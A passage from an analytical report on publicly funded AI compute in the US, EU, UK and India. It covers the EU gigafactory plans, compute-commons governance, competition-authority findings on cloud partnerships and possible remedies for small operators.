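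### How much public compute exists?

The table compares chips already available with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Programme | AI chips available | Share of world AI compute | Who supplies the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | No single count, because partners lend time on their own systems | Not comparable | Federal agencies and companies |
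| EU AI Factories | About 24,000 in Jupiter, the largest system | 0.12% | Nvidia, for Jupiter |
| EU AI gigafactories | None yet | 0% | Probably American chip designers |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, the largest system | 0.03% | Nvidia, for Isambard-AI |
| India's subsidised GPUs | About 38,000 by late 2025 | 0.2% | Private cloud companies, with mostly Nvidia chips |

The shares are calculated by counting each chip as one H100. This is accurate for Jupiter and Isambard-AI, whose chips have the H100's peak speed, but India's total mixes faster and slower chips. The three total about 67,000 chips, or 8% of what CoreWeave alone owned.

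Britain lets researchers and companies use public supercomputers for free. India's government instead pays up to 40% of the price when start-ups, researchers and students rent computing time from approved private companies that own the chips.

NAIRR mostly passes on computing time that others provide. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent (GovExec, 2026). It serves researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions (GovCIO Media, *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*). The pilot brought together NSF, 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the partners.

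Bruch (2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre. NSF says the centre will coordinate the suppliers and run the user portal. The award averages $7 million a year, which would rent only about 245 H100s at the median reserved price of November 2026, even if the centre spent all of it on chips.

*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) complained that the US government had neither fully authorised nor fully funded NAIRR. It also warned that if a government buys chips only once, they may end up "plentiful but obsolete". If the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a programme that never bought another chip would lose about 97% of its share in four years.

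### Europe's gigafactories

EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, oversees 19 AI Factories, centres that offer computing time and technical help. The EU now wants up to seven much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000.

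The EU's planned AI gigafactories would have 600,000 chips in total. If these were all Nvidia GB300s, they would provide about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 7.5% of the world total at the end of 2025. But nobody has built one of the gigafactories yet. EuroHPC JU opened the competition in July 2026 with a November deadline, then moved it to 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the others. Some governments needed more time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The sites were originally meant to be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

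The sites would reach full size only in a second phase. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) lists the most that the EU would pay for each site, which adds up to:

first phase: 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

second phase: 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion

National governments would match these amounts, for a total of €10 billion in public money. Private investors would add about €20 billion. However, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU has committed only about €1 billion, enough for the first phase. The rest depends on an EU budget that governments haven't agreed on.

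Public users would get only part of the computing time at sites the EU helps fund. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more countries together pay at least as much. The EU and these countries get computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the EU pays 17% and the countries pay the same, public users get 34% of the time, and the companies that run the site can use or sell the other 66%.

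If €10 billion bought 34% of the equipment, all of it would cost about €29 billion, or €49,000 per chip including servers and networking. The first phase could have about 250,000 chips, which would cost €12 billion at that price. The €2 billion of public money would buy only about 16% of the first phase's computing time, equivalent to 41,000 chips.

If those were GB300s, the public share would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the world total at the end of 2025. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, the same capacity would be only about 0.05% of it by mid-2028. It would still be several times more than European researchers can get from Jupiter, but far too little to change who owns most of the world's compute.

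AI gigafactories wouldn't end Europe's dependence on American chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for them. EuroHPC JU may negotiate framework contracts that all seven sites could use. These contracts would give the sites more bargaining power than separate orders, but wouldn't help a university that buys one server.

### Is public compute independent?

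An operator that needs a state's approval doesn't have independent compute, so strictly speaking none of these programmes provides it. But how much officials decide depends on how much compute an applicant wants. The EU's AI Factories have three types of access for companies, whose limits come from IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025):

| Access | Chip-hours | How applicants get it | What the chip-hours could provide |
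|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | First come, first served, within two working days | Eight chips for 26 days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | First come, first served, within four working days | 1,000 chips for 10–50 hours |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million | Expert review, about two weeks after a deadline | 1,000 chips for 2–100 days |

For the smallest amount of computing time, EuroHPC JU checks only whether the applicant is eligible and the project is technically suitable, and projects do not compete with each other (EuroHPC JU, *Playground Access to AI factories*, 2025). This is similar to opening an account with a cloud company, except that the time is free for small AI companies. Other industrial users may have to pay, according to LUMI, a supercomputer centre in Finland.

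The start-up could gain a lot from Large Scale access. If the chips were as fast as H100s, 2.4 million chip-hours would be enough to train a model the size of Covenant-72B seven times. The same time would cost $7.8 million at the median reserved price. But the allocation lasts at most a year and is meant for innovation, so the start-up couldn't rely on it to serve paying customers.

Few companies could get the largest allocation. Industrial AI users receive up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's share of computing time, according to a presentation by the ADR Association (2025). EuroHPC JU paid for half of Jupiter. If it gets half of Jupiter's computing time, industrial users could have the equivalent of up to 3,600 Jupiter chips, or about 31.5 million chip-hours a year. Thirteen start-ups with the largest allocation would use all of it.

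The university group would apply through a separate programme for science and EU-funded projects. The programme offers 20,000–90,000 node-hours over six months, with expert review. On a supercomputer with four chips per node, even the minimum is 80,000 chip-hours, more than the group's eight-chip server could provide in a year. The group could keep its server for everyday work and apply for public time for larger runs.

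The volunteer can't apply to either programme as a private individual. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* limit access to companies, universities, research institutes and public authorities.

A public committee has no competing AI model to protect, so it has less reason than Google to turn away a promising start-up, but it may have other preferences. The gigafactory regulation lets EuroHPC JU's governing board set special access rules for projects it considers strategic for the EU. Any contract with a non-EU customer that might raise security concerns also needs a public body's approval, even when the capacity is privately funded.

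Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that private control threatens people's rights most when a service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. The same four conditions can be used to judge a public committee that allocates compute. A rejected applicant is much better off if the committee publishes its criteria and allows appeals, and if other suppliers have chips to rent.

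Public programmes can also leave researchers dependent on companies. Marciniak argues that universities need enough computing power to examine leading AI systems without relying on the firms that built them. A company's cloud credits may steer researchers towards topics that suit its platform. A NAIRR user who studied OpenAI's models with resources from OpenAI would need approval from a public programme and still depend on the company under study.

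### Could users govern a compute commons?

A commons is a resource that a community manages under its own rules. In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders with free access to a pasture will overgraze it, since each gains from an extra animal while everyone shares the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for generations. These communities decided who could use the resource, set limits, watched for cheating and punished repeat offenders more severely.

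In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies Ostrom's ideas to AI. He argues that a compute commons is necessary because compute is easy to meter and owners can easily deny people access to it. The same properties make a commons difficult to maintain, because the community must continually resist the obvious option of renting its chips to the highest bidder.

Compute is an odd fit for Ostrom's theory. Garrido-Merchán defines a common-pool resource as one from which it is difficult to exclude people, like a fishery in open water, but a data centre can block a user in seconds. Software can also count everyone's chip-hours and enforce a limit, which solves the problem of overuse that worried Hardin. The harder problem for a compute commons is paying for the chips and replacing them every few years.

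Ten universities that each have a server with eight H200s could pool them in a small commons. Each could then use all 80 chips for 36 days a year instead of eight chips all year, which would allow larger runs without adding chips. If each group had been using its server only 40% of the time, other members could use the idle hours. The universities would have to agree on whose deadlines came first, and each would give up the right to use its own server whenever it liked.

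By this standard, NAIRR is only what Garrido-Merchán calls a "quasi-commons", because administrators decide who is eligible and how much computing time they get. He considers EuroHPC JU the clearest example of another of Ostrom's principles, in which local bodies work within larger ones, but like NAIRR, it doesn't let its users write the rules.

BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, shows that researchers can organise a large training run on public hardware. The BigScience collaboration trained it on a French supercomputer in 2022, using about 366 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took 3.9 × 10²³ operations, about four-fifths as many as Covenant-72B took four years later. The researchers shared control of the project but needed the French state to grant them computing time.

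Garrido-Merchán also warns that shared compute doesn't spread power if one company keeps the resulting model to itself. The gigafactory regulation partly addresses this by allowing free computing time for European projects that develop leading open models, if they win an EU-wide competition and make the models widely available. The university group could then benefit even if it never got time at a gigafactory, provided it could run the finished model.

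### What competition authorities have found

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue or profits and some control or exclusivity, and that the AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and for the AI developers in them to switch clouds, but did not conclude that the deals were illegal.

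The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships and decided that none counted as a merger it could investigate. Merger law often depends on whether one company has gained enough influence over another, so it may not cover a chip contract, even one that ties up a large part of the supply.

A separate CMA inquiry into cloud services ended in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the British market for basic cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The inquiry group blamed technical barriers, fees for moving data, and Microsoft's software licences. It recommended that the CMA investigate both companies under newer powers that would let it set binding rules for them.

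In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the stricter rules of the EU's Digital Markets Act.

An AI developer's bargaining power can change its deal with a cloud provider faster than a competition authority does. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. It gave up that right in October 2025. OpenAI could negotiate these changes because other suppliers wanted its business, an advantage few start-ups have.

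### Which remedies would help small operators?

#### Portability

Portability means customers can move their data and software to another company. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud companies from charging customers for switching. This would save the start-up little. If it had 500 terabytes of training data and its provider charged $0.05 per gigabyte to move it, leaving would cost $25,000. That is less than 0.1% of the $28.6 million that 1,000 H100s cost to rent for a year.

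The start-up would save much more if its software ran well on another type of chip, or if it could leave a long contract early. Marciniak also points out that moving can require changes to security procedures and staff training. Rules for compatible software could reduce some of these costs, but none of this helps unless another company has 1,000 linked chips available.

#### Access terms

An authority could require a dominant cloud company to treat competing AI developers like its other customers. This would matter most when chips are scarce, but the company could then reject a competitor on the grounds that its data centres were full. To check this, the authority would need records of who had asked for chips, what they had offered and who had received them.

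Such a rule also might not give small customers the prices that large ones pay. Serving one customer who rents a million chips costs less per chip than serving a thousand small customers, so a cloud company could defend some discounts.

#### Limits on exclusive deals

A ban on exclusive contracts would stop a cloud company from requiring an AI developer to use only its chips. It would do less to limit contracts that reserve a very large amount of capacity. An authority could also require neoclouds to keep, say, 10% of their chips for customers who want fewer than 2,000. A neocloud with 50,000 chips would then set aside 5,000, enough for five start-ups using 1,000 each.

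Such a requirement could backfire, because lenders might charge neoclouds more or finance fewer new chips if part of the capacity had no long-term contract. The rule would be less risky if it applied only to existing data centres, or if it let the neocloud sell unused capacity to anyone after a few weeks.

### Can antitrust reach the chipmakers?

Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated parts of the supply chain because they are under foreign or state control. He expects export controls and industrial policy to matter more there. The argument is convincing for gallium refining in China, where a foreign antitrust authority has almost no influence over the state, but it is too strong for chips and memory.

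In the 2000s, four foreign memory makers, Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix), Infineon and Elpida, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to pay about $730 million in fines. They had factories abroad but sold memory to American computer makers. If today's three HBM makers agreed to limit output, they could face similar cases in several countries.

Some of the most important suppliers are American, including Nvidia, Micron and two of the three largest makers of chip-design software. The FTC sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm, a British chip-design company, in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. ASML is foreign to the FTC, but it is based in the EU, where the European Commission enforces competition law.

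Merger control could also keep memory from becoming more concentrated. Akimitsu's score of 4,174 for HBM fits market shares of 57%, 22% and 21%. If the two smaller makers merged, the score would rise by:

2 × 22 × 21 = 924

American guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the market concentration score by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. This merger would raise the score for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to about 5,100. A competition authority would have strong grounds to oppose it, even if one of the companies were Korean.

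Akimitsu is more convincing when he writes that merger review cannot "compel a second firm into existence". A court could restrict ASML's contracts or fine it for abusing its position, but neither would give chipmakers another supplier of lithography machines. Splitting the company might even reduce output for years.

Antitrust law therefore applies further up the supply chain than Akimitsu suggests, though it works mainly by stopping harmful conduct. High prices alone are rarely illegal in the United States. If memory is expensive because AI companies want more than factories can produce, antitrust authorities have no cartel to break up, and the university group will still pay more for its server.

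### Adding chips or sharing them out

Because HBM is scarce, a government that buys AI chips mostly takes them from another buyer. At 288 gigabytes per chip, the gigafactories' first 250,000 chips would need 72 million gigabytes of HBM. If HBM cost $15 per gigabyte in 2025, the $35 billion market came to about 2.3 billion gigabytes, and the order would be about 3% of that year's supply. That is too little to affect prices much, but other buyers still couldn't get those chips.

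| Measure | Effect on the supply of chips |
|---|---|
| Gigafactories | Move chips to Europe at first, but long commitments could encourage new production |
| NAIRR | Shares out time on its partners' systems |
| Rental subsidies, as in India | Help some users outbid others, but may encourage clouds to buy more chips |
| Pooling university servers | Gets more work from existing chips |
| Easier switching between clouds | Adds no chips, but makes idle ones easier to use |
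| Reserved capacity for small customers | Moves chips from large customers, and may discourage new investment |
| Action against price-fixing | Can add supply if a cartel has been holding back production |
| Limits on computing per unit of AI output | May free chips by encouraging efficiency |

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes that regulators give companies computing allowances and let efficient companies sell what they don't need. For example, if the allowance were 60 billion operations per token and a start-up's model used only 40 billion, the start-up could sell a third of its allowance and spend the money on more chips.

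The result depends on how regulators distribute the allowances. In emissions trading, some governments base them on past use. Under that approach, a hyperscaler would receive many allowances and a new start-up none, unless small companies were exempt. Allowances based on current output would be fairer to newcomers. But the system would not add any chips, and companies might use the efficiency gains to serve more customers instead of leaving hardware for others.

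Measures that only share out chips can help small operators greatly, because they need so few. Setting aside 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have provided 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 100 start-ups with 1,000 chips each and 12,500 university groups with eight each. This would have had little effect on the largest customers, but someone would have had to choose the recipients.
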